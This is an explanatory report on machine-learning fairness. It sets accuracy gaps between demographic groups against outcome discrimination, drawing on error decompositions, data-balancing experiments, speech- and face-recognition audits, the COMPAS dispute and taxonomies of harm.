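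A model may predict less accurately for a smaller group for either of two reasons. Sometimes no model of the chosen type can fit both groups well, so training favors the larger one. In other cases, a model that fits both groups exists, but the data include too few examples from the smaller group for training to find it. Collecting more examples solves the problem only in the second case.

### A feature that works backwards

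Suppose a model is trained on data about 1,000 people, 900 from group A and 100 from group B. Its only input is a yes/no feature, which is "yes" for half the people in each group. The feature matches the label for 90% of group A but only 10% of group B, where a "yes" usually means the label is "no". The model can copy the feature, reverse it, always predict "yes" or always predict "no".

| Rule | Error in A | Error in B | Average error with 900 from A, 100 from B | Average error with 500 from each |
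|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the feature | 10% | 90% | 18% | 50% |
| Reverse the feature | 90% | 10% | 82% | 50% |
| Always yes, or always no | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Ordinary training settles on copying the feature. This produces 90 errors in each group, but group B has only 100 people.

The problem shows up in the true positive rates, which are 90% for group A and 10% for group B. Comparing selection rates would miss it because the model predicts "yes" for half of each group, which satisfies demographic parity exactly. The base rate is also 50% in both groups.

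Balancing the data doesn't help. Under every rule, the two groups' error rates add up to 100%, so any improvement for one group raises the other's error rate by the same amount. With 500 people from each group, the average error is therefore always 50%, the same as tossing a coin. If group B became the majority, the model would learn to reverse the feature, and group A would get the 90% error rate. With the group column, or another feature that indicates group membership, the model could copy the feature for group A and reverse it for group B, with 10% error in each.

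Real features rarely reverse so completely, but they can be more useful in one group than in another. Du and colleagues describe an analysis of a face classifier that relied on the eye region in lighter-skinned faces and on the nose and chin in darker-skinned ones. A deep network can learn both strategies, but if its training data includes too few darker-skinned faces, it may learn only the one that works for the majority. In that case, adding more such faces should help.

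### Noise, bias and variance

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, tell these situations apart by splitting each group's error into three parts. They consider training the same type of model many times, each time on a new random sample of the same size. For each person there is a best possible prediction, given their features and group, and a typical prediction, which for yes/no outcomes is the majority vote of the trained models.

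- Noise is the error that remains even with the best possible predictions, because the features leave out something that affects the outcome.
- Bias is the error of the typical prediction compared with the best possible one. It arises when the type of model is unsuitable, as when a straight line has to fit a curve. In this technical sense, bias has nothing to do with prejudice.
- Variance is the average difference between the individual models' predictions and the typical one. It is large when the sample is small and the model is flexible enough to fit its quirks.

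The three parts add up to the group's expected error, so the gap between two groups is the sum of three smaller gaps:

gap in error = | gap in noise + gap in bias + gap in variance |

These smaller gaps can have opposite signs and cancel out, so two groups may have equal error for different reasons. For example, one group may be harder to predict, while the model fits the other poorly.

For yes/no predictions, the formula needs weights on noise and variance because two mistakes can cancel. In the backwards feature example, the best possible prediction for someone in group B is the opposite of their feature, and it is wrong 10% of the time. The model always predicts the feature itself, so its bias is 100% in group B and zero in group A. But the model is right in the 10% of group B cases where the best prediction is wrong, so noise subtracts 10 percentage points from the error in group B, while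 it adds 10 in group A. Variance is practically zero because nearly every sample leads to the same rule. The total error is therefore 90% in group B and 10% in group A, as before. A larger or more balanced sample cannot close this gap because it comes from bias.

Chen and colleagues' Proposition 1 states that if two groups differ in noise, no model can have equal expected error in both unless it gets additional information or has more bias or variance than the best possible classifier. This is because the best possible classifier has no bias or variance, so its gap in error equals the gap in noise, and only extra bias or variance can offset that gap. Suppose noise is 5% in group A and 12% in group B. With the existing features, no model can get group B's error below 12%, so the only way to make the errors equal is to make predictions for group A worse, which is levelling down because group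 A loses and nobody gains.

The noise for a group can change, however, because it depends on what the developers measured. A hospital may reduce it by adding laboratory results to its data. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend adding new features to reduce noise, collecting more examples to reduce variance, and using a different type of model to reduce bias.

On real data, researchers can estimate the variance term of the decomposition by training on repeated subsamples, but with many features they cannot estimate noise reliably without further assumptions. Because noise does not depend on the model, comparing two models on the same data can reveal a difference in bias even when the amount of noise is unknown.

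### How error falls as data accumulate

A learning curve shows how error changes with the number of training examples. Chen and colleagues assume that, for large enough samples, each group's curve has the form

error = αn^(−β) + δ

where n is the number of examples from the group. The first term shrinks as n grows, at a speed set by β. The floor, δ, is the error that would remain with unlimited data, and consists of noise and any lasting bias. The table takes α = 1 and β = 0.5 and compares two floors.

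| Examples from the group | Error with a floor of 5% | Error with a floor of 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 22% |
| 400 | 10% | 17% |
| 10,000 | 6% | 13% |
| Unlimited | 5% | 12% |

If group A has 10,000 examples, group B has 100 and both have an error floor of 5%, the gap in error is 9 points and is entirely due to group B's shortage of data. If group B's floor is 12%, the gap is 16 points. Collecting 9,900 more examples from group B would then remove 9 of those points, but the other 7 would remain even with unlimited data for both groups. The returns also diminish, as the first 300 extra examples cut group B's error by 5 points and the next 9,600 cut it by 4.

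This curve counts only the group's own examples, although a model can also learn about one group from another. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, add a term for the total number of examples from all groups, N:

error = σ²n^(−p) + τ²N^(−q) + δ

Here σ² and τ² determine how much the two kinds of data matter, and p and q determine how quickly their benefits diminish. The balance varied greatly between datasets. For photographs of animals and vehicles, τ was almost zero, so only examples from the same group mattered. For reviews of history and fantasy books, the total number of reviews mattered more than the number from the genre in question. For skin lesions, data from older patients improved predictions for patients under 55, but data from younger patients did little to improve predictions for older ones.

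Rolf and colleagues also derive a result that qualifies Du and colleagues' explanation. Suppose that a developer can choose whom to collect data from, that every group has the same learning curve, and that each group's own data affect its error. Average error across the population is then lowest when small groups make up a larger share of the sample than of the population. With p = 0.5, a group that makes up 10% of the population should supply about 19% of the examples, because an extra example reduces error more in a small sample than in a large one. So minimising average error favours the majority when a model is fitted to existing data, but it is a poor reason to collect very little data from a minority.

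Predictions from learning curves are fragile because several different curves may fit the same results. Rolf and colleagues used pilot samples of 5,000 book reviews to predict the best mix of genres for a larger collection. On average, the predicted mix served the worse-off genre better than an equal mix did. But across ten pilots, the recommended share of one genre in a collection of 40,000 ranged from almost zero to 82%.

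### Income, intensive care and book reviews

Chen and colleagues applied their method to three datasets. In the first, they used a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict which of 32,561 adults in American census data earned more than $50,000 a year. They did not give the model the person's gender. Men made up 67% of the data, yet the model's error rate was about 8.5 percentage points higher for men, contrary to the majority-first explanation. One reason may be that only 10% of the women earned more than $50,000, compared with 30% of the men, which made women's incomes easier to predict. Using one estimation method, they found noise of between 10% and 19% for men and between 4% and 7% for women.

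The model also made different types of error for women and men. It missed 44.8% of high-earning women and 38.8% of high-earning men, although the margins of error overlap. It wrongly classed 3.3% of lower-earning women and 11.1% of lower-earning men as high earners. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced the gap in missed high earners by 40%. Chen and colleagues estimated that with unlimited data, this gap would settle at about 4 percentage points and the gap in false positives at about 8. The false-positive gap was already 7.8 points, so more data of the same kind probably would not narrow it.

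The gap between women and men was much larger among managers and executives, who made up 12% of the sample, than in the sample overall. In this group, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women but only 15.7% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the available features explained managers' pay better for men than for women, and that more detailed job categories might help.

The second study used data from 25,879 adults at a Boston hospital to predict whether intensive-care patients would die in hospital. The model was a logistic regression on the 10,000 most frequent words in the notes from the patients' first 48 hours, and its AUC was 0.81. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, although they made up only 3.4% of the sample and white patients made up 70.8%. Patients recorded as "Other" had the highest error.

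| Group | Share of patients | Died in hospital | Error among cancer patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 70.8% | 13.4% | 18.5% |
| Other | 14.8% | 18.4% | 30.2% |
| Black | 8.8% | 10.9% | 25.4% |
| Hispanic | 3.4% | 10.3% | 12.3% |
| Asian | 2.2% | 14.2% | 21.6% |

Differences in death rates may explain part of this pattern, since a model that predicts survival for nearly everyone will be right more often in a group where fewer people die. Hispanic patients had the lowest death rate and "Other" patients the highest. But death rates cannot explain all of it, because Black and Hispanic patients died at similar rates but had very different error rates.

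More examples reduced some of the differences between groups. For cancer patients, however, Chen and colleagues estimated that adding examples would not necessarily reduce error for every group. They recommended collecting more information about each patient instead, such as laboratory results and a fuller medical history.

The book-review study fits the scarcity explanation best. The task was to predict the 1-to-5 rating that accompanied each of 13,244 reviews, only 18% of which were of books by women. The mean squared error was 0.358 for books by women and 0.224 for books by men. Chen and colleagues then fixed the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and varied the number for women's books from a tenth of that to the same number. As the women's share rose, the error for women's books went from above the error for men's to far below it, so even in this study equal numbers of reviews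 did not produce equal errors.

The estimated floors for the two groups were also nearly equal, at 0.0011 and 0.0013. Floors this low would mean that a model with enough reviews could predict ratings almost perfectly, which is hard to believe. The experiment that varied the number of reviews is much better evidence than the extrapolated curve.

### Experiments that change the training mix

Comparing groups in an existing dataset cannot establish that imbalance caused a gap, since the groups may differ in other ways. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports better performance on men than on women in three X-ray datasets, and worse performance on the youngest and oldest patients, who were under-represented. But X-rays of the very old may also be harder to read. A better test is to keep the size of the training set fixed, change each group's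 share and measure the error again.

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained three types of network to recognise diseases in chest X-rays. They used two public datasets and varied the share of female patients from 0 to 100% in steps of 25 points. For each disease, they kept the number of cases the same for both sexes. Networks trained only on men did worse on women, and vice versa. Even when a sex made up 25% of the training data, networks performed significantly worse on it than networks trained on an equal mix. Networks trained on the equal mix did not perform significantly worse on either sex than networks trained on that sex alone.

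Rolf and colleagues varied groups' shares of the training data across the full range in five datasets and found that performance suffered most when a group was nearly absent. In the photographs of animals and vehicles, average error rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training data. For skin lesions, it rose when patients aged 55 and over made up less than 20%. Between these extremes, the average hardly changed, but the errors of individual groups could still change considerably, so a developer who tracks only the average could miss a large shift in errors from one group to another.

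Results for face recognition are less favourable to balancing. Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, trained a network called ArcFace on 89 different mixes of four racial categories. Every mix contained 5,000 people with 18 photographs each. The test was to decide whether two photographs showed the same person, so guessing would be right half the time. Three of the mixes gave these accuracies:

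| People in the training data | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 from each category | 71.7% | 71.7% | 80.7% | 75.3% |
| 1,500 African, about 1,167 from each other category | 73.0% | 71.8% | 79.3% | 75.2% |
| 2,000 African, 1,000 from each other category | 74.5% | 71.9% | 80.3% | 75.6% |

When trained on equal numbers of people from each group, the network was still 9 points more accurate on Caucasian faces than on African or Asian ones. Adding African faces narrowed the gap for that group with little loss of accuracy for the others. Small differences between training mixes should be treated with caution, though. Replacing about 80 of the 1,500 African people with Indian people raised the variance of the four groups' accuracies, which Gwilliam and colleagues use to measure bias, from 8.2 to 12.2, and such a large increase from such a small change seems due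 to chance.

A separate experiment trained ArcFace on one racial category at a time. More surprisingly, the model scored lower on Asian faces after training on Asian faces (71.8%) than after training on African faces (75.0%) or Caucasian faces (76.4%). One possible reason is that the Asian and Indian faces filled more of the picture in the training photographs than in the test photographs, so training on them prepared the model less well for the test.

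The kind of data mattered as well as the amount. In nearly every comparison, adding 12,500 photographs of people already in the dataset improved accuracy more than adding the same number of photographs of new people. *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025) argues that face images from the same demographic category do not all contribute equally to accuracy on that category. It balances the data using continuous labels instead of categories, and reports lower bias on two measures.

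Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, tried to predict when the mix of groups in the training data would affect performance. They took partly trained networks and trained them further on 11 mixes, with a group's share ranging from 0 to 100%. The tasks included finding fluid around the lungs in X-rays, classifying skin lesions and detecting toxic comments. The X-ray network did equally well on older patients whether or not the further training included any. The skin-lesion network was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had not trained on any images from that source.

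Three common explanations did not reliably predict which groups would benefit from a larger share of the training data: scarcity in the original data, lower initial accuracy, and an uneven balance of positive and negative labels. Patients with support devices, for example, made up less than 20% of the original X-ray data, but the network's predictions for them did not improve with more examples.

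Alloula and colleagues' own explanation depends on how differently a network represents the groups internally. They compare members of two groups who have the same label, and measure the distance between their representations on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If that distance is at most ε, and only the network's last layer changes, they prove that

change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

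For instance, if ε = 0.01 and overall accuracy stays the same, changing the mix could not move a group's accuracy by more than 2 percentage points. The paper's experiment with coloured digits illustrates the idea. A network that sorts digits into odd and even does not need colour, so it represents red and green digits alike, and training on red ones prepares it for green ones. But it does need to recognise the digits themselves, so training on low digits does not prepare it for high ones.

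The measured distance also predicted how much the mix mattered in the real datasets. In two X-ray foundation models, balancing the data by sex or race had little effect, but balancing it by X-ray angle or procedure type raised accuracy by about 3 points.

This seems to contradict Larrazabal and colleagues, who found that the balance of the sexes in the training data mattered for chest X-rays. The difference may come from the networks' earlier training. Larrazabal and colleagues started from a network trained on everyday photographs and retrained all of it. Alloula and colleagues mostly retrained only the last layer of networks already trained on X-rays of both sexes. When they trained whole networks, the mix of sexes had effects up to ten times as large. But Alloula and colleagues also cite work by Weng and colleagues (2023) in which performance on women's medical images stayed the same or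 fell as the share of women in the training data rose, so earlier training may not fully explain the difference.

Some gaps in error between groups arise after training, when developers choose the cut-off that turns scores into decisions. Lotfinia and colleagues studied 133 medical imaging models, each with one cut-off for all patients, and traced differences in error by race and gender to that shared cut-off. If healthy people in one group tend to get higher scores than healthy people in another, more of them will score above the cut-off and get false alarms. This can happen even if the model ranks sick patients above healthy ones equally well in every group.

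There is therefore good experimental evidence that under-representation can cause quality disparity, but it is a poor default explanation. Adding data from the worse-off group helped with women's chest X-rays, women's books and African faces. It did little or nothing for some cancer patients, for X-rays of patients with support devices or for the backwards feature. Group size alone did not distinguish the cases where adding data helped from the others.

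### Error rates since Gender Shades

The best-known audit of this kind is Gender Shades, Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 test of face-analysis software. It tested how accurately the software classified people's gender, not whether it could identify them, and its figures are now out of date. Rolf and colleagues note that companies responded by collecting more data from the groups their systems had performed poorly on, which reduced the errors and often raised overall accuracy.

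For speech recognition, the corresponding early result is from 2020, when Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial systems. The systems' average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers, according to *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026). The word error rate is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. The gap remained when the researchers compared identical phrases, so it came from how the systems processed sound rather than from differences in vocabulary.

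Newer systems make far fewer errors, but the racial gap remains. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested nine models on about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading the same set of sentences. Black speakers had the highest error rate in all nine. The difference between Black and White speakers was statistically clear in all but OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3, which had error rates of 10.3% for Black speakers and 9.4% for White speakers.

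Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had the lowest error rate for Black speakers, at 8.5%. It also had the largest relative gap between Black and White speakers, because its rate for White speakers was only 2.8%. An older model, Wav2Vec2, had the smallest ratio between the worst-served and best-served groups, but it got 41.6% of Black speakers' words wrong. A Black user would be much better off with the Qwen model, despite its larger relative gap. When Ginjala and colleagues silenced 30% of each recording, errors rose so much for everyone that the ratio between ethnic groups shrank in every model. They recommend reporting each group's error rate alongside any measure of the gap.

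Some of their results are hard to attribute to a shortage of data. The small version of Whisper had an error rate of 17.6% on Indian-accented English, the medium version 13.2% and the large version 19.0%. The large version often added words nobody had said, either repeating a phrase or inventing a plausible sentence. It turned "grow sea monkeys" into "go and see what happens". It rarely added words when the speaker had an American or Canadian accent. Ginjala and colleagues conclude that the design of a model's sound-processing part matters more for fairness than the size of its language model.

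The gaps between accents have also persisted. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 prominent systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. Each set compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish English to 26 for Vietnamese English. It narrowed significantly over time in only two of the eight sets, though with only 16 systems, the test could have missed a slow improvement in the other six. Vietnamese English was in one of the two sets that improved, but even the system that handled it best had a gap of 10 points.

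Progress was also uneven. From one generation of systems to the next, the error rate for a minority accent sometimes rose by as much as 65 points, while performance on standard American English stayed reliably good. Metzger and colleagues attribute this partly to what developers test. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the technical reports for these systems accounted for different accents. Developers who never test an accent will not notice when a new model handles it worse, regardless of the training data.

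Prediction quality can differ by one demographic attribute but not another. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026), which tested models that transcribe individual speech sounds, found similar error rates for men and women in three datasets. In one of those datasets, error rates were highest for speakers in the "Latino" and "Asian" accent groups.

It is less clear what counts as a quality disparity in a language model. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "capability fairness" for performance that is "equal, or justifiably different, across groups". Du and colleagues' definition of quality disparity does not mention justified differences. Capability fairness also covers both how accurately a model answers questions about a group and how well it understands the group's members when they write in their own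 dialect. Only the dialect problem resembles a speech recogniser that works poorly for some users. Of the 17 benchmarks that Rauh and colleagues reviewed, seven measured capability, and only two of those tested how well models handled text in a group's own dialect.

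## Whether the two classes are distinct and complete

If the two classes are distinct, an engineer who knows which one a problem belongs to also knows what to repair. This claim has three premises:

1. Each class can occur without the other. A model can treat a group worse without being less accurate for it, and can be less accurate for a group without treating it worse.
2. The classes have different causes (information about group membership, or a shortage of good data).
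3. The classes do different harm (lost opportunities, or poor service).

The premise about causes has exceptions, such as the biased label in the health-cost algorithm and the accuracy gaps that come from missing features. The other two premises and the idea that two classes are enough still need testing. Du and colleagues write only that unfairness can "generally" be put into one class or the other, which leaves some room for exceptions.

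### The four combinations

The table below uses unequal selection rates as a rough sign of outcome discrimination, since counts cannot show whether a model relies on group membership. It uses unequal overall accuracy as the sign of quality disparity.

| | Equal selection rates | Unequal selection rates |
|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy | Neither: a medical test finds 90% of cases in both groups | Unequal outcomes only: a bank shortlists 43% of experienced workers and 34% of young ones, and is wrong about 30% of each |
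| Unequal accuracy | Unequal accuracy only: the bank shortlists 30% of each group, but is wrong about 17% of experienced workers and 26% of young ones | Both: the medical test finds 90% of cases in group A and 50% in group B |

The bank comes from a hypothetical example in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*. It has 6,000 mortgage applications from experienced workers, a third of whom would repay on time, and 2,000 from young workers, a tenth of whom would. One version of its model shortlists 70% of the good borrowers and 30% of the bad ones in both groups. All the error rates are equal, and the selection rates differ only because the base rates do. Another version shortlists 10% of the bad borrowers among experienced workers but 26% among young ones. This equalises the selection rates, but the model makes more mistakes about young workers. The postcode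 model and the backwards feature from earlier sections are more extreme cases of the same two combinations.

Each sign can therefore appear without the other, so the first premise holds as far as measurement goes. The cell marked "both" is more problematic. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, 200 of whom have the disease, and the test never gives a false alarm. It finds 180 cases in group A and 100 in group B.

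| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases found | 180 | 100 |
| Cases missed | 20 | 100 |
| Selection rate | 18% | 10% |
| Error rate | 2% | 10% |

The gaps in selection and error are both 8 percentage points and consist of the same 80 people. An auditor comparing selection rates would find a ratio of 0.56, well below the usual threshold of 0.8, and might look for a proxy for group membership, while an engineer counting errors might collect more data on group B. If a positive result leads to treatment, group B is losing a medical resource, the kind of harm Du and colleagues associate with discrimination. Yet the test may not use group membership at all. It may have been trained on too few patients in group B to detect the disease as it appears in them.

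### How unequal errors produce unequal outcomes

The overlap follows from the formula given earlier for a group's selection rate, b × true positive rate + (1 − b) × false positive rate, where b is the base rate. For group A in the screening example, this is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.18. If two groups have the same base rate, subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

gap in selection = b × gap in true positive rate + (1 − b) × gap in false positive rate

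The left side can be nonzero only if at least one term on the right is nonzero. So when base rates are equal, unequal selection rates always mean that at least one error rate also differs.

Prediction outcome discrimination can occur even when overall accuracy is equal, because different kinds of error can balance. Suppose that half of each group would repay a loan. The lender approves 90% of good borrowers and 30% of bad ones in group A, but 70% of good borrowers and 10% of bad ones in group B. It therefore approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, and is wrong about 20% of each. Most of the mistakes favour applicants in group A and hurt applicants in group B, but a check of overall accuracy alone would not reveal this.

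When base rates differ, they can account for part of the gap in selection rates, but there is no single correct way to calculate how much. In the report's first example, the lender's gap is 40 points. It would shrink to 24 points if the lender applied group A's true and false positive rates to group B, and to 12 if it applied group B's rates to group A. Unequal error rates therefore account for either 16 or 28 points of the gap, depending on which group serves as the standard.

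### Where equalized odds belongs

Du and colleagues use equalized odds to evaluate remedies for discrimination via input, although equalized odds compares error rates. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning* also shows the overlap between the two classes in how it matches measures to harms. It pairs demographic parity with harms of allocation, and a cap on each group's average loss mainly with harms of service quality, but equal opportunity and equalized odds can be used to diagnose either.

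With equal base rates, the relationship is exact. A group's error rate consists of its missed positives and its false positives, so

gap in error = (1 − b) × gap in false positive rate − b × gap in true positive rate

Adding this equation to the one for the selection gap leaves only the false positive rates, and subtracting it leaves only the true positive rates. So if selection and accuracy are both equal, the true and false positive rates are equal too. A model therefore satisfies equalized odds exactly when it satisfies both demographic parity and accuracy parity. A violation of equalized odds means that at least one of the two signs is present, but it doesn't show which.

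This result depends on the equal base rates. Suppose the bank in the mortgage example shortlists 30% of each group at random. It satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds, because every applicant has the same chance of being shortlisted, regardless of group or whether they would repay. But it is wrong about 43% of experienced workers and 34% of young ones. Fewer young workers would repay, so turning most of them away is more often correct. Because the bank chose at random, this difference in accuracy doesn't reflect better knowledge of either group.

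### The COMPAS dispute

The most famous argument about algorithmic fairness concerns a system that is hard to place in either class. COMPAS, made by the company Northpointe, scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared its scores with what happened to defendants in Broward County, Florida, over the following two years. These are its results for Black and white defendants, counting a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend:

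| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as reoffending | 51% | 39% |
| Scored medium or high risk | 59% | 35% |
| Overall accuracy | 64% | 67% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of those flagged who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the false positive rates. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely to have received a medium or high score. Northpointe answered that a given score meant roughly the same thing for both groups, as the last row suggests. Narayanan (2025) notes in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that the system satisfies calibration, which requires that people with the same score reoffend equally often regardless of group.

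Du and colleagues list a recidivism system under discrimination via input. Their own measure of quality, overall accuracy, shows little sign of a disparity, since it differs by only 3 points between Black and white defendants. But ProPublica objected to the system's errors. It more often wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk, which can keep a person in jail, and more often wrongly rated white defendants as low risk.

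Could Northpointe have satisfied its critics and kept its own standard? Alexandra Chouldechova showed that it could not, so long as the base rates differed and the predictions were imperfect. Her result is about the share of flagged people who reoffend, known as the positive predictive value, or PPV. Rearranging its definition gives

false positive rate = b / (1 − b) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × true positive rate

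If two groups have the same PPV and the same true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Take 1,000 people from each of two groups, with a PPV and a true positive rate of 60% in both:

- In the group with a base rate of 50%, 500 people reoffend and the model flags 300 of them. For its flags to be right 60% of the time, it must flag 500 people in all, so 200 flags are wrong. That is 40% of the 500 people who do not reoffend.
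- In the group with a base rate of 40%, the model flags 240 of the 400 who reoffend and 400 people in all. The 160 wrong flags are 27% of the 600 people who do not reoffend.

The exceptions are a model that makes no false positives and one that finds no true ones.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result for scores that express a probability. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, equal average scores for the people in each group who reoffend, and equal average scores for those who do not. All three can hold only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. The reason is that calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate. If y is the average score of people who reoffend and x the average score of those who don't, then

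b × y + (1 − b) × x = b

which rearranges to x = (1 − y) × b / (1 − b). The same x and y can satisfy this equation for two different base rates only when y is 1 and x is 0, meaning that the model is certain about everyone and always right.

These results, usually presented as a conflict between definitions of fairness, also complicate the two-class division. PPV, false positive rates and false negative rates all describe the quality of predictions, so the conflict is within the second class. When base rates differ, "equal quality" has no single meaning, and a developer who equalises one kind of quality may have to make another unequal.

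The theorems also take the labels as given. In *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, Suresh and Guttag (2021) attribute the false positives in COMPAS to measurement. Systems of this kind learn from arrests, and police patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily, so the same behaviour is more likely to lead to an arrest there. If they are right, the base rates in the table are distorted, because some of the apparent difference in reoffending is a difference in policing, and every error rate is measured against a faulty record. Removing a proxy or collecting more arrest data would not correct that record.

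### When poor accuracy costs more than service

Du and colleagues associate quality disparity with lower-stakes uses, but the intensive-care models mentioned earlier are a counterexample, since a wrong prediction could affect how closely doctors watch a patient.

Face recognition doesn't reliably fit either class. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop, after software wrongly matched his driving-licence photograph to a still from the shop's security video. They held him for about 30 hours, and in 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000. One false match doesn't show that the software was less accurate for Black people. But in 2019 NIST, the American standards agency, had tested 189 face-recognition algorithms and found that many produced more false matches for Black and Asian faces than for white faces. Where police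 use such software, people in the groups it matches less accurately face a higher risk of arrest. The police also contributed to the mistake by showing Williams's photograph to a security contractor who had seen only the video, and treating her choice as an identification.

Smaller failures can also deprive people of opportunities. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, give the example of recorded job interviews, where software that works badly for some applicants may lower their chances of being hired. They also describe harms that an error count leaves out. People whom a voice assistant misunderstands change how they speak, spend longer on the task and feel that the product was not meant for them. On this account, a group's measured error rate may understate the problem, because its members have already done extra work to lower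 it.

An allocation can also be unfair because of the errors behind it. Weerts, Dudík and colleagues (2023), in *Fairlearn*, give the health-cost algorithm as their example of an allocation harm because it was less likely to select Black patients for extra care than white patients "of similar health". Comparing selection rates among equally sick patients is close to comparing true positive rates. If the algorithm had identified sick patients equally well in both groups, this complaint would not have arisen.

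The type of harm depends on how people use a prediction. They can use the same face-matching program, with the same error rates, to unlock a phone or to identify a suspect. The type of harm is therefore not enough to determine the cause, and the third premise doesn't hold in general, although it describes many ordinary cases well enough.

### Harms that belong to neither class

Many schemes classify unfairness by harm, and most of these have more than two categories. In 2017, Kate Crawford and others drew an influential distinction between allocative harms, which withhold resources, and representational harms, which degrade or stereotype a group. Du and colleagues' two classes correspond to allocative harms and quality-of-service harms, with no separate class for representational harms.

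Fairlearn lists four types of harm: allocation, quality of service, stereotyping and erasure. A search engine that completes a query with a cliché about an ethnic group is an example of stereotyping, and a text generator that produces nothing useful when asked about female scientists of the 1800s is an example of erasure. Fairlearn deliberately defines unfairness by harm rather than by cause, because the causes overlap, aggravate one another and are hard to tell apart. This is a direct objection to Du and colleagues' method, because their classes join a harm to a cause.

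Shelby and colleagues reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and arrived at five types:

| Type of harm | Examples |
|---|---|
| Representational | Stereotyping, demeaning or erasing a group |
| Allocative | Loss of a job, loan or home |
| Quality of service | Extra effort, alienation, loss of a product's benefits |
| Interpersonal | Harassment, loss of privacy, loss of control |
| Societal | Misinformation, wrongful arrest, environmental damage |

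Shelby and colleagues place wrongful arrest among harms to the legal system, under the societal heading, even when the immediate cause is a failure to recognise a face. Their five types of harm are not exclusive, and they warn that a single system may cause several at once. Their list is also much broader than fairness, since it includes harms that don't come from predictions about people, such as a data centre using too much water.

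Stereotyping is the most serious omission for a theory of unfairness. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, offer unusually exact definitions, which treat a system's output as an act with effects in the world:

- Stereotyping presents a group's members as alike and as different from other people, and treats the shared trait as a mark of truly belonging to the group.
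- Demeaning lowers a group by presenting it as different, without making the trait a test of membership.
- Erasure denies differences that matter socially, as when a text asserts that bisexuality does not exist.

Flattering stereotypes also count. None of the three definitions involves a label or a selection rate, because generating a sentence doesn't necessarily involve selecting anyone, and there is often no correct answer to compare the sentence with.

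Generated text is arguably outside the survey's scope, since the survey is about predictive models. But the survey's own examples include software that rated sentences as angrier when they contained African American names. Nobody lost a job or a loan in that experiment, and Du and colleagues describe the result as a stereotype. They could classify it as outcome discrimination only if that class covered any unfavourable output, even output that doesn't decide who gets something.

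The two classes also miss models that are equally bad for everyone, which pass both tests and so fall in the cell marked "neither". Narayanan argues that this is the usual problem with software that assesses job applicants from video interviews or games. Journalists tested one such product, Retorio, and found that digitally adding a bookshelf to the background greatly raised an applicant's score. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has allowed an independent audit of whether its product predicts job performance. Employers also use these tools mainly for low-paid jobs, so they mostly burden poorer applicants. Comparing groups within one system cannot detect this, because applicants for better-paid jobs are mostly outside the system.

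Narayanan argues more broadly that comparing groups is too narrow a way to judge these systems. Even if COMPAS had no racial disparity, it would raise the question of whether a state may detain people for crimes they have not committed. In the Netherlands, a system used in the 2010s to accuse people of welfare fraud led to a scandal that brought down the government in 2021, and Narayanan counts it among the cases where the root problem was that people had no proper way to appeal. These objections concern how institutions treat everyone, so a taxonomy of group unfairness can reasonably leave them out. Because it does, finding neither class of unfairness in a system is weak evidence that the system is just.

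### Classifying by source

Suresh and Guttag identify seven sources of harm and classify them by the stage at which they arise, from data collection to the use of the finished system.

| Source | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | Accurate data reflect an unjust or unequal world | Software that learns word meanings from text links "nurse" with women |
| Representation bias | The data contain too little about some people | About 45% of ImageNet's photographs come from the United States and 1% from China |
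| Measurement bias | A feature or label is a poor measure, or a worse one for some groups | Arrests stand in for crimes |
| Aggregation bias | One model serves groups that need different ones | A general language tool takes song lyrics in Chicago teenagers' posts for threats |
| Learning bias | A choice made in training widens a gap | Compressing a model preserves what it knows about common cases and loses rare ones |
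| Evaluation bias | The test data do not resemble the people the model will serve | Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% and 7.4% of two standard sets of test photographs |
| Deployment bias | People use the model for something it was not built to do | Courts use a score for the risk of reoffending to decide the length of a sentence |

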